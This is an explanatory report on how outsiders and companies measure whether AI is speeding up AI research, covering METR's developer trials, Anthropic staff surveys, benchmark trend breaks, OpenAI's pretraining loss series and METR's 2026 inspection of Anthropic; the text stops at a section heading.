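Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to measure directly how AI affected the speed of 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed the saving had been 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

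The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025. According to Platformer, the developers mainly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 models, before agents that work unattended were widely used. The gap between the developers' estimates of their speed and the measured results is less out of date, because surveys still ask people to make the same kind of estimate.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Across more than 800 tasks, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18% and the new developers' time by 4%. The confidence intervals run from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the new ones, so both include zero effect. METR still thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data "only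 very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

The trouble was that a growing share of developers refused to join the study because it would forbid AI for half of their tasks, and they were probably the people who gained most from AI. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said that they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI.

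A trial understates how much time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks it would speed up. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that each take four hours by hand. If AI halves the time for five of them and does nothing for the others, it saves 10 hours out of 40, or 25%. If she withholds three of the five tasks that AI would speed up, the trial covers only seven tasks, and AI saves 4 hours out of 28, or 14%. If she withholds all five, the trial finds no effect.

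Other problems made the recorded times hard to interpret. Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, and they didn't know how much of that time to record. Some also produced better or worse code, or wrote more tests, when they could use AI. METR's options include running shorter and better-paid trials, using fixed tasks, and randomly assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. The last option would stop developers from choosing which tasks to withhold, but would probably drive away even more of the enthusiasts.

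Trials of this kind also get harder to run as AI improves. If AI makes a task four times faster, the group without AI takes four times as long, and people have more reason to refuse to work without it. Even a perfect trial of open-source developers would not settle how much AI speeds up work at Anthropic or OpenAI, where staff have newer models and do different work. A company could run the experiment on its own researchers, but it would have to stop some of them from using its best tool for a while.

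### What Anthropic's staff reported

Surveying staff is much cheaper than running experiments. Anthropic has surveyed its staff about successive models and published the results in system cards. The table gives the main surveys up to mid-2026, with percentage gains converted into multiples.

| Model | Who answered | What Anthropic asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Fewer than 20, all heavy users | Their gain in productivity | Median 2 times, mean above 3 |
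| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | Their gain in productivity | From 1.3 to 8 times, mean 2.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 130 research staff, in March 2026 | Output compared with having no AI | About 4 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | Whether it could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer | 1 said it already could; 4 gave it a 50% chance after three months of work on its scaffold |

The multiples in the table don't show a reliable trend. The number of people changed from a handful to 130, and Anthropic reported a median for one model, a mean for another and, in the system card for Mythos Preview, a geometric mean, which gives less weight to extreme answers. One person's answer can shift an ordinary mean noticeably in a small sample. If only one employee gave the 8-fold answer for Opus 4.6, leaving it out would lower the average from 2.5 to about 2.2.

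Percentages from such small groups are no more reliable. One person in 18 is 6%, but even if the 18 were a random sample, the true share among all staff could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 27%. Anthropic suspected that fewer people would have called Mythos Preview a replacement if the company had discussed the question with them, as happened with the previous model. Such conversations may correct misunderstandings, but if a company asks only people who gave alarming answers to reconsider, the count can fall but not rise.

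When the fourfold figure appeared in April, Redwood Research objected that the public did not know what question staff had been asked or how long they had spent answering it. Anthropic described the question in June 2026. It had asked staff to estimate how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic referred readers to the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 for the method, and said it expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower, partly because many respondents might not have thought carefully about the definition.

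The answer to "how much faster are you?" depends on the definition of speed-up. Redwood Research separates serial uplift, in which every employee works faster at everything, from the time that last week's work would have taken without AI. The two can differ widely. In an example from METR, a researcher spends 90% of her week as before and the other 10% on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, that week's work would have taken 3.9 weeks, so she could truthfully report a nearly fourfold speed-up. But the website may hardly matter, and she would never have built it without AI.

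### Speed and value in a larger survey

METR (2026) therefore asked about value as well as speed. Between February and April 2026 it surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. On three questions about how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. One of those questions was how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them.

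These answers are not measurements either. Two of the three value questions should have produced roughly matching answers, but the answers differed meaningfully. METR looked closely at the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could check the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

Respondents also estimated, looking back, that their gain in value in March 2025 was 1.3 times. That is close to what developers in METR's first trial believed about themselves that spring, when timing showed that they had slowed down. The two groups are different, so the comparison proves little about any individual, but it gives no reason to think that people in 2026 judged their speed better than people in 2025 did.

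METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value. They may have been more realistic, because they knew about the gap between what people believe about AI's effect on their work and what has been measured. They may equally have overcorrected, or done work that AI speeds up less. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. Its sample was far from representative, since only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and people with strong views on AI had more reason to reply.

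### METR's review of the risk report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey as part of its argument that Claude Opus 4.6 carried very little risk of catastrophe from automated research. METR reviewed that argument in May and found that the survey provided little evidence either way. It also found that Anthropic had wrongly counted one missing answer as a "no". In a group of 16, one answer shifts a result by about 6 percentage points.

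METR's broader objection was that Anthropic's survey mainly asked whether AI could replace researchers, when research could speed up substantially well before that. Staff could all answer "no" and still be working much faster than before. METR recommended that Anthropic improve the survey and report other evidence that would give earlier warning.

METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because of its own tests and because no one had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating a key field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the risk report alone. METR published its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. In June, Anthropic acknowledged METR's finding that developers can overestimate their gains from AI, but still considered a large uplift plausible.

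### From uplift to the pace of progress

Anthropic estimated in the Mythos Preview system card that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift roughly ten times the fourfold one its staff reported, or about 40-fold. If the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of uplift, the exponent is about 0.19, and the fourfold uplift would have made progress only about 30% faster.

Redwood Research's calculation uses the formula that Kwa borrowed and gives a very different answer, in which a fourfold uplift makes research about 2.15 times as fast. The estimate attributes about two-thirds of progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress becomes about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling overall progress would take an uplift of about 5.3. If the staff's answer is right, Anthropic was either far from its threshold or quite close to it, depending on a formula that Anthropic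 had not published. Redwood Research thought the staff's answer was wrong. The calculation's author guessed, with low confidence, that serial uplift was about 1.55, and wrote that believing in a true fourfold uplift would cut their median forecast for a fully automated coder from four years to 1.3.

In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic investigated and found that each contribution was real but smaller than, or different from, what staff had first described. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic checked only claimed contributions, so it would have missed any that nobody had noticed.

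### Biases in both directions

The largest known bias comes from people misjudging their own time. In METR's 2025 trial, work that felt as if it took 80 minutes took 119, so the developers overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same proportional error, their reported fourfold uplift would be about 2.7-fold. The error may differ between people, tools and tasks.

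The choice of tasks adds to the bias, as METR's website example shows, and so does the choice of people. Anthropic's staff use AI more than staff at almost any other company, and they are judging their employer's product. Employees who answer a message in a few seconds are also likely to remember the agent that saved them a day and forget the one that wasted their afternoon.

Other biases make these estimates too low. Questions about a person's own productivity leave out work that agents do on their own and the effect of reorganising a whole team around AI. An estimate based on speed can also be too low if AI makes a more valuable project possible, since the researcher may compare only the time taken and ignore the added value. Staff answered the poll about Mythos Preview before its announcement in April, when they had probably not yet learned how to use it fully. People who have worked with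 AI for two years may also struggle to imagine working without it, and compare the new model with the last one instead.

The company's safety policy may also lead staff to give lower estimates. High uplift brings Anthropic closer to a threshold with burdensome obligations, so staff who want to avoid those obligations have a reason to answer cautiously.

The surveys of early 2026 probably overstated the speedup, since Anthropic thought its own figure was too high and METR found the same error when it could check. But the size of the correction is a guess, and it may have changed since. The same doubts apply to the average speedup of about 12 times from the informal polls of autumn 2026. If a company asked the same people the same question every few months, a constant bias would at least cancel out of the trend.

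METR suggests putting the questions to managers or people who study productivity, who may have a less flattering view than the staff. It also proposes asking workers how much money they would accept to give up AI for a month, then taking it away from some of them at random. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep the tools for a month, but no respondent had to pay.

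## What public data show: staff, computing power, spending and the pace of released models

Anyone can check job listings, chip prices, revenue and the scores of released models, whereas surveys and trials need the cooperation of a company or at least its staff. But these public measures are hard to read as signs of automation because they also change when a company grows for other reasons, and AI companies have been growing very fast.

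### Headcount and hiring

If AI takes over researchers' work, a company should eventually need fewer researchers for the same results. Chan and colleagues think outsiders could start estimating headcount now, since sites such as LinkedIn show where people work. They would count only people who develop models, not those who work on products, sales or legal matters. Public totals, like the staff counts that Whitfill and Wu used, rarely separate these groups.

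A company can also automate research and hire researchers at the same time. Let u be uplift, and let g be the growth in a company's demand for research from other causes, such as new funding. Let ε be the response of that demand to cheaper research, so that a 1% fall in the labour needed per result makes the company want about ε% more results. The number of researchers then changes by a factor of

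H = g × u^(ε − 1).

Suppose AI doubles each researcher's output (u = 2) and demand responds weakly (ε = 0.5). Without new funding, the company cuts its research staff by 29%. If funding triples its demand for research, it employs 2.1 times as many researchers as before. If demand responds strongly (ε = 1.5), the company hires 41% more researchers even without new funding, because more projects are now worth doing. An outsider sees only the headcount, H, which could be the same at a company with no uplift.

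The mix of research jobs may be a more useful sign than the total, because new funding tends to raise all research hiring and so affects the ratio between jobs less. If AI helps research engineers more than research scientists, as Toner and colleagues found, the ratio of engineers to scientists should fall, though a change of strategy could also lower it. Chan and colleagues suggest another sign, a widening gap between the most and least productive researchers, which outsiders might partly see in salaries. But top salaries also rise when rivals compete for the same few people.

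There is little reason to expect AI to have had a clear effect on headcount yet, since almost none of the Anthropic staff surveyed about Claude Mythos Preview thought it could already replace an entry-level colleague. But a company might stop hiring juniors before AI can replace them if it expects that to happen soon. A drop in job listings would then be evidence of managers' forecasts rather than of what AI can already do.

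### Computing power and its price

In 2024, many frontier companies stopped disclosing how much computing power they use for pretraining, according to Chan and colleagues, though the EU's AI Act requires some disclosure. Outsiders can still use spending to estimate roughly how a company divides its computing power. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, about $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on serving customers. Most of the research and training money paid for experiments, not for the final training runs of released models.

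These figures are a baseline from before agents did much research. The estimate mentioned earlier is that 44% of OpenAI's computing power served customers in 2025, compared with about 29% of spending the year before. If the two figures are comparable, research got a smaller share of the chips just as staff began to use coding agents. The number of customers was growing rapidly, so the decline isn't evidence for or against automation. To detect automation, an outsider would need to separate the chips that run a company's own agents from those that run experiments. Spending totals don't separate them, and the only evidence on the split is partial figures from the companies themselves.

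The market price of computing power is a less direct sign, but no single AI company controls it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the essayist Benjamin Todd argues that the price of renting a chip should rise towards the value of the work it can do. In spring 2026 an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, rented for around $2 an hour and could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. That is about 20 cents per worker-hour. If each worker were as good as a remote employee earning $50 an hour, the chip would produce $500 worth of work an hour.

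The price had historically fallen by around 30% a year, but it rose by 30% in the four months before Todd wrote. He suggests that Anthropic's Claude Code and Cowork may have caused the rise, because they could do an hour's coding task for $0.30 when a person would charge $30. If so, the rise reflects general customer demand, of which AI research is only a small part. Higher prices also make experiments more expensive, so they may slow the AI research they are meant to indicate.

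### Spending on chips and on people

Chan and colleagues define the capital share as computing costs divided by all research spending. It should rise as AI takes over work that a company paid people to do, but it is a very crude measure. The table starts with a hypothetical company that spends $1 billion a year on research staff and $5 billion on computing power for research, which is what Epoch AI estimated OpenAI spent on it in 2024.

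| Change | Computing ($ billion) | Pay ($ billion) | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 1.0 | 83% |
| Company buys twice the computing power for larger training runs | 10.0 | 1.0 | 91% |
| Chip rental prices rise by 30% | 6.5 | 1.0 | 87% |
| Agents replace a fifth of the staff and cost $0.1 billion to run | 5.1 | 0.8 | 86% |
| Same, and pay for the remaining staff rises by a quarter | 5.1 | 1.0 | 84% |

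Replacing a fifth of the researchers raises the share by three points. A rise in chip prices raises it more, and a large purchase of chips raises it much more. The increase from replacing researchers almost disappears if the remaining staff earn more because their work has become more valuable, which Chan and colleagues expect to happen before full automation.

Cheaper chips can change the balance too. In the production function described earlier, a company that divides its budget well spends on computing power, relative to pay, in proportion to

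(w/r)^(σ − 1),

where w is pay, r the price of computing power and σ the elasticity of substitution between them. Suppose chips get 30% cheaper in a year and pay stays the same. With Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate of σ, 2.58, spending on chips relative to pay rises by 76%. With their lower estimate, near zero, it falls by 30%. Neither change involves any automation.

Revenue has a similar problem. Todd calls it his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game, and it also pays for more chips. The combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing steadily at 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic at about 10 times, so the combined growth rate would rise as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, even if neither company grew faster.

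Steady growth at two companies can produce such a pattern. If one starts with revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and the other starts with 10 and grows 10-fold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. Anthropic's growth did speed up in the first quarter of 2026, when its revenue tripled, an annualised rate of 81-fold. Todd doubts that this pace could continue, because there isn't enough computing power to serve so many customers.

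### Finding a break in a trend

Benchmark scores of released models are a more direct measure of the pace of AI progress. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, nearly twice the earlier pace. A later edition, with data to September 2026, puts the rise at 14 points a year since September 2024. Between GPT-5 (150 in August 2025) and GPT-6 Astra (167 in September 2026), the rate was about 16 points a year.

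The difference between 14 or 15 points a year and 16 is too small to matter, since the rate would have been 15 if Astra had scored one point lower. The choice of models matters more. The index rose about 9 points a year from GPT-4 to OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, about 12 from o1 to GPT-5, and about 16 from GPT-5 to Astra. Those rates suggest steady acceleration, but they rest on four models from one company. Epoch AI's line, which uses the best models from all companies, has been close to straight since 2024.

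To look for a break, an analyst fits a straight line to the scores and then a line with a bend in it,

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T),

where t is time, T the date of the bend, b the slope before it and c the change in slope. In the discussion *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, the original poster proposed treating the change as a fluke unless the bent line fitted better. A commenter objected that it always will, because the extra parameter can be used to match the last point exactly.

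Statisticians therefore penalize each extra parameter. The bent line has two more than the straight one, so under the Bayesian information criterion, a common rule, its gain in fit must exceed 2 × ln n, where n is the number of models. That gain is n × ln(E₁/E₂), where E₁ and E₂ are the sums of the squared errors of the straight and bent lines. Suppose nine models lie within about a point of a straight trend and a tenth scores 5 points above it. E₁ is then about 23 and E₂ about 7, so the gain is 12 and the penalty only 4.6. The bent line passes this test by a wide margin, although a single model produced the break.

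We can't tell from the rule whether the break will last. Suppose these models came out every three months and their scores followed a trend of 15 points a year. The table shows how many points above the ninth model the eleventh and twelfth should score, under three explanations of the tenth model's score.

| Explanation of the tenth model | Eleventh | Twelfth |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is now faster for good | 17.5 | 26.3 |
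| A one-time jump, then the old pace | 12.5 | 16.3 |
| A fluke, then the old trend | 7.5 | 11.3 |

All three fit the first ten models equally well. One or two more models of the same kind would usually settle the question. If the eleventh is smaller and cheaper, a low score may reflect only its size.

Even a lasting acceleration in AI progress need not come from automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested four measures for a change in trend around 2024 and found faster progress in three. The change came when companies began to use much more reinforcement learning, to spend more computing power on running models, and to train models to reason before answering. AI tools did little of the research at the time. The fourth measure, an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no change in trend, as a single straight line fitted it best. The benchmark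 gives models five attempts at working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not concentrated on such conditions.

### The argument over Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview was a real case of the tenth model in that example. Anthropic fitted bent lines to AECI, its own version of the index, and the results depended heavily on where it put the bend. Putting it at Claude Opus 4.5 gave a 1.86-fold speedup, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, while putting it one model later, at Opus 4.6, gave a 4.28-fold speedup, to 67.4 points a year. The later estimate reflects little more than the jump to Mythos Preview itself.

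Soon after the announcement, Todd noted an apparent conflict between two indexes. On Anthropic's index, Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months. On Epoch AI's index, outside estimates put it at about 161, which was on trend. A reader pointed out that both results came from the same data. Ramez Naam had made the outside estimate by converting Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale so that people could compare Mythos Preview with models from OpenAI and Google.

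The disagreement comes from comparing Mythos Preview with different models. It was far ahead of Anthropic's earlier models but roughly where the industry's best model was expected to be. Todd noted that Anthropic had lagged behind on the index, so the jump may only show that it caught up.

Todd also considered whether an unusually large training run could explain Mythos Preview's result. The model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested it was about five times larger. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, 2.7 times the effective computing power adds about 6.5 points, so five times as much would add about 10, more than the 5.8 points by which Mythos Preview exceeded Anthropic's trend. Price is a rough guide to size, and the old trend already included some growth in computing power, but a larger run could plausibly explain the whole excess. Gains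 from this source couldn't continue at that pace, because a company can't keep making its models five times larger every two months.

Under Todd's two other explanations, the faster progress would last. AI might have learned general planning skills that make ever longer tasks easier, or it might have made Anthropic's researchers fast enough to triple the pace of progress. Todd doubted the second because he estimated that AI had made researchers about 1.6 times as productive, not 4 times as staff reported, and that this would speed up progress only about 1.2 times. He thought a fluke or a large training run most likely, but did not rule out the others.

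He also said that if Mythos Preview was as far ahead as Anthropic's index implied, its 80% time horizon on METR's benchmark should be around six hours. The measured figure was about four hours. Opus 4.6 had reached about one hour two months earlier, so this was still a much bigger gain than a doubling every four months would give. The jump in coding ability was probably real, though smaller than the index suggested.

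The next releases are better evidence on whether the faster pace lasted. Opus 4.7 was close to the old trend line, though it was probably a smaller model. If the industry had kept up three times its usual pace after April, the best ECI score would have reached almost 180 by September. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, almost exactly what the usual pace predicts from a score of 161 in April. A modest acceleration is harder to rule out, because 1.5 times the usual pace would have given about 170, and an error of a few points could hide the difference.

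Public data on Mythos therefore fit a one-time jump better than a lasting break in the trend. METR found a lasting break when it included Anthropic's unreleased models. But when dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with different subsets of models, a jump at Mythos plus a slope 1.63 times steeper also fitted quite well.

### How much computing power a given score takes

As algorithms improve, the computing power needed to reach a fixed score should fall. If a company needs half as much as it did last year, its efficiency has doubled. Automated research should speed up this fall, especially when a company finds better methods without buying more chips.

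The estimates of efficiency growth mentioned earlier range from about 3-fold to 10-fold a year. If AI doubled the pace of improvement, a company would make two years' progress in one, and a 3-fold yearly gain would become 9-fold. That change is about as large as the gap between the lowest and highest current estimates, so only a series of estimates made in the same way every year could reveal it.

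Efficiency also depends on scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison between the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 arithmetic operations of training, and 26 times as efficient at 30 times that scale. The same invention can therefore look about four times as important in a larger test, and a company that makes its training runs larger will seem to have found better algorithms. The measure also ignores the highest score models can reach. Reaching 50% on a benchmark could take less computing power every year while no model got beyond 75%.

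### OpenAI's pretraining record

In Jakub Pachocki's essay of 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a different kind of series, the log-perplexity of each model after pretraining (lower is better). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis written two days later with Tom Cunningham, fitted a bent line to the 13 models. In the fit, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model.

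Those slopes mean that the typical probability a model gives to the correct token used to grow by about 2% a year and now grows by about 17%. The Free Press Journal reported that Pachocki expects new transformative abilities when models reach a score of 0.68 to 0.7, though OpenAI doesn't know what they will be. A company starting at 0.76, the score of OpenAI's mathematics model, would reach 0.7 in about five months at the new rate and almost three years at the old one.

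The old rate is an average over two very different periods. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is about as large as the total fall the slow line implies from 2022 to early 2026. OpenAI then made almost no lasting progress on this measure for nearly three years, up to GPT-5.2, and after that made a lot within months.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) attributes the recent rapid progress mostly to human researchers and calls this explanation "the null hypothesis to beat". On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding better methods. It then solved those problems, applied the stored-up methods together and had plenty of spare computing power for larger runs. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described the model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research arriving at once. gw also calculated that the five or six months between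 Spud and GPT-6.2 were long enough for another big training run. If this account is right, progress should slow once the backlog of methods is used up.

OpenAI also attributes the fall only partly to automation, but the two accounts differ about 2027. If stored-up work explains the fall, progress should slow that year, whereas Pachocki expects it to speed up. The next few models will provide evidence about which account is right that the first 13 can't.

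The measurement may also explain part of the shape. thezvi reported that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspected an artefact, and that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may also have affected the results. Suppose two models predict a passage of code equally well, each with a total loss of 80. If one model's tokenizer cuts the passage into 100 tokens and the other's into 125, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.64, so the first model looks worse. If OpenAI's newer tokenizer uses fewer tokens and OpenAI didn't correct for this, models after GPT-4 look worse than they are, and part of the flat period may not be real. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman suggested reporting bits per byte, which doesn't depend on how a tokenizer divides the text.

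The test text is narrow. It comes from OpenAI's internal codebase, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). If it includes code that OpenAI's models wrote, later models may predict it well for reasons that have little to do with general ability. The METR fit also uses release dates. When a company shortens the lag between training and release, two models trained six months apart may come out three months apart, which makes the curve look twice as steep.

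### Would a published series be a better sign?

Pachocki proposed the measure mainly so that companies could agree not to go below a certain log-perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted that he set no first limit or date. As a sign of the pace of research, regular measurements would have two large advantages over public benchmarks. A company can measure a model as soon as pretraining ends, even if it never releases the model. Every model is also tested on the same text, so the test doesn't need replacing when models get too good for it.

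The main limitation of log-perplexity is that it leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the ECI rose by about 24 points while log-perplexity hardly moved. In 2026, by contrast, log-perplexity began falling much faster, while the best ECI score among released models stayed close to its earlier trend until September. Part of the difference may come from the delay between improving pretraining and releasing the resulting models. Gains from reinforcement learning may also have slowed as gains from pretraining grew.

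Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score doesn't prove accuracy, PYMNTS reported. For example, two models might each fill two gaps in a text with the word they give the highest probability. The first gives the correct words probabilities of 90% and 10% and gets one gap right. The second gives each correct word 45% and a wrong word 55%, so it gets both gaps wrong, yet it has the lower log-perplexity, 0.80 against 1.20. Across billions of tokens, log-perplexity and accuracy usually improve together, so the difference matters more for comparing two similar models than for a trend over years.

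Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December, ten days before the end of the quiet period that thezvi had thought might stop it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows that Anthropic's loss also falls over time. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but argued that limits based on loss would have drawbacks that a complete scheme must offset. Readers can't yet use the two companies' curves to rank their models, but they can still use each curve to see whether that company is speeding up.

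The series would be much more useful if companies published the date each training run ended and the computing power it used. The dates would remove the effect of changes in the delay between training and release. The computing power would let outsiders tell how much of a gain came from larger runs and how much from better methods. Outsiders would still have to ask the companies whether people or AI had found those methods.

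## The outside inspection of Anthropic in 2026

Public data can show that a company's models are improving faster, but not whether people or AI systems are responsible. METR questioned Anthropic's researchers and compared their answers with the company's records. On 5 November 2026 it concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Outsiders can check some of the evidence for the faster pace but very little of the evidence for its cause.

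### What METR could see

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay for the work but let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data. METR published a list of the material it received, which thezvi quoted at length. The table groups this material by the question it can help answer.

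| What Anthropic provided | What it can help to settle |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores of internal models, with sample tasks and the amount agents spent on them | Whether models are improving faster |
| Computing power used for each part of training, and the history of algorithmic efficiency | Whether more chips or better methods explain the change |
| Headcount, and which staff contributed to which advances | Whether hiring explains it |
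| Surveys of uplift by team, code output and spending on AI agents | How much the staff depend on AI |
| Internal documents on autonomous research contributions | Whether AI achieves anything important without people |
| About 15 interviews with key staff | How the researchers themselves explain the change |

METR studied records and interviewed people but did not test the newest models. It neither asked for nor received access to them, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, so it relied on Anthropic's own scores. The interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic refused to share information. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic employees whom it considered the best informed on measuring acceleration. These employees collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on the work. Their help probably made the assessment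 more accurate, but it also meant that Anthropic prepared much of the evidence.

A clear acceleration would have been surprising in theory, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on larger training runs. METR thought a large speed-up would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input. After seeing the records, most of the project's staff came to believe the speed-up was about twofold. Some still disagreed, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

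### From benchmark scores to a growth rate

The public part of the case rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic applies Epoch AI's method to a mixture of public and internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. The method gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

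1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results, so models can share a scale even if they took different tests. On a benchmark with a steepness of 1, a rise from 50% to 80% counts as much as a rise from 80% to 94%, because each multiplies the odds of success by about four.

METR found that AECI rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's system cards from spring 2026 give the earlier rate as roughly 14 to 16 points a year, which would make the later rate about 26 to 30 points a year.

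The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumed distribution of task difficulty. When METR changed that distribution, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

If the formula above used the bell curve instead of the logistic curve, the rise from 80% to 94% would count for about 14% less than the rise from 50% to 80%. A curve with longer tails would make it count for more. Recent models score near the top of many benchmarks, so the choice of curve affects the recent rate more than the earlier one. The benchmark data therefore can't rule out a speed-up as small as 1.1, although the published interval seems to exclude it.

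Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate also falls to 1.4 if METR includes models from other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. For example, if Anthropic's rate before October 2025 was really 20 points a year and not 15, today's 28.5 points would be a speed-up of 1.4. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' scores misleading. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

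### What the unreleased models added

The estimate rose from 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card to 1.9 when Models 2, 3 and 4, which Anthropic has not released, were included. More importantly, the newer models made a lasting change of pace look more likely than a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old pace.

Six months of progress adds 7.5 points at 15 points a year, and 15 points at twice that rate. The two explanations therefore give predictions 7.5 points apart for models that finished training six months after Mythos Preview, a gap several times the usual scatter around the trend. Even dprkay's alternative fit, which allowed for a jump at Mythos, had a slope 1.63 times steeper than before, so accepting the jump would lower METR's estimate without removing the acceleration.

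Three models are still few, and METR had to decide what date to give each one. For a model that was never released to the public, it could use the day when most of Anthropic's staff got access. But mixing internal dates for new models with release dates for old ones would make recent progress look too fast. If staff got one model two months before its release and another a year after that release, the true interval between them would be 14 months. An analyst who mixed the two kinds of date would count 12 and overstate the rate of progress by a sixth.

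### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR thought that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%. This figure was a judgement rather than a calculation, and METR called it substantially uncertain. METR reached it by excluding one rival explanation and comparing the others with the records and interviews.

METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the explanation. Anthropic's training runs could have kept growing at the same rate as before without causing any acceleration. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, 2.7 times the effective computing power adds 6.5 points. An extra 13.5 points a year would therefore need effective computing power to grow by a further factor of about eight each year, on top of the usual increase. METR had the records of training compute, and a change of that size would be hard to miss,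 so its confidence on this point is credible, although outsiders can't see the records.

Hiring is harder to rule out as a cause of the speed-up. One researcher told METR it was probably the biggest factor. The company also had more money for experiments, better data and several years of accumulated methods. METR thought such causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI later became the bigger cause. The single trend line METR fitted after October 2025 can't show that change, because it would look the same whatever caused the gains. Evidence for the change must come from the interviews and the redacted records.

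Another researcher described how AI could have made the difference. Coding up one idea used to take the team one or two days, so it left some experiments undone. With AI it tested many more, according to Brinsa. This would speed up research only if Anthropic had the chips to run the extra experiments and some of the ideas were good. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. That counts against the lower of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, under which extra labour achieves nothing without extra chips. However, METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and Anthropic removed the analysis from the public version.

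Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI. That share is needed to work out how much faster AI alone has made the company. The table is based on the assumption that the contributions of AI and of everything else can be added together.

| Total speed-up | AI responsible for half the increase | For 80% | For all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
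| 3 | 2 | 2.6 | 3 |

On METR's central estimates, AI alone would have made Anthropic's progress about 1.8 times as fast. If hiring caused more of the change than METR believed, the figure could be 1.5 or less.

### Why the staff polls counted for little

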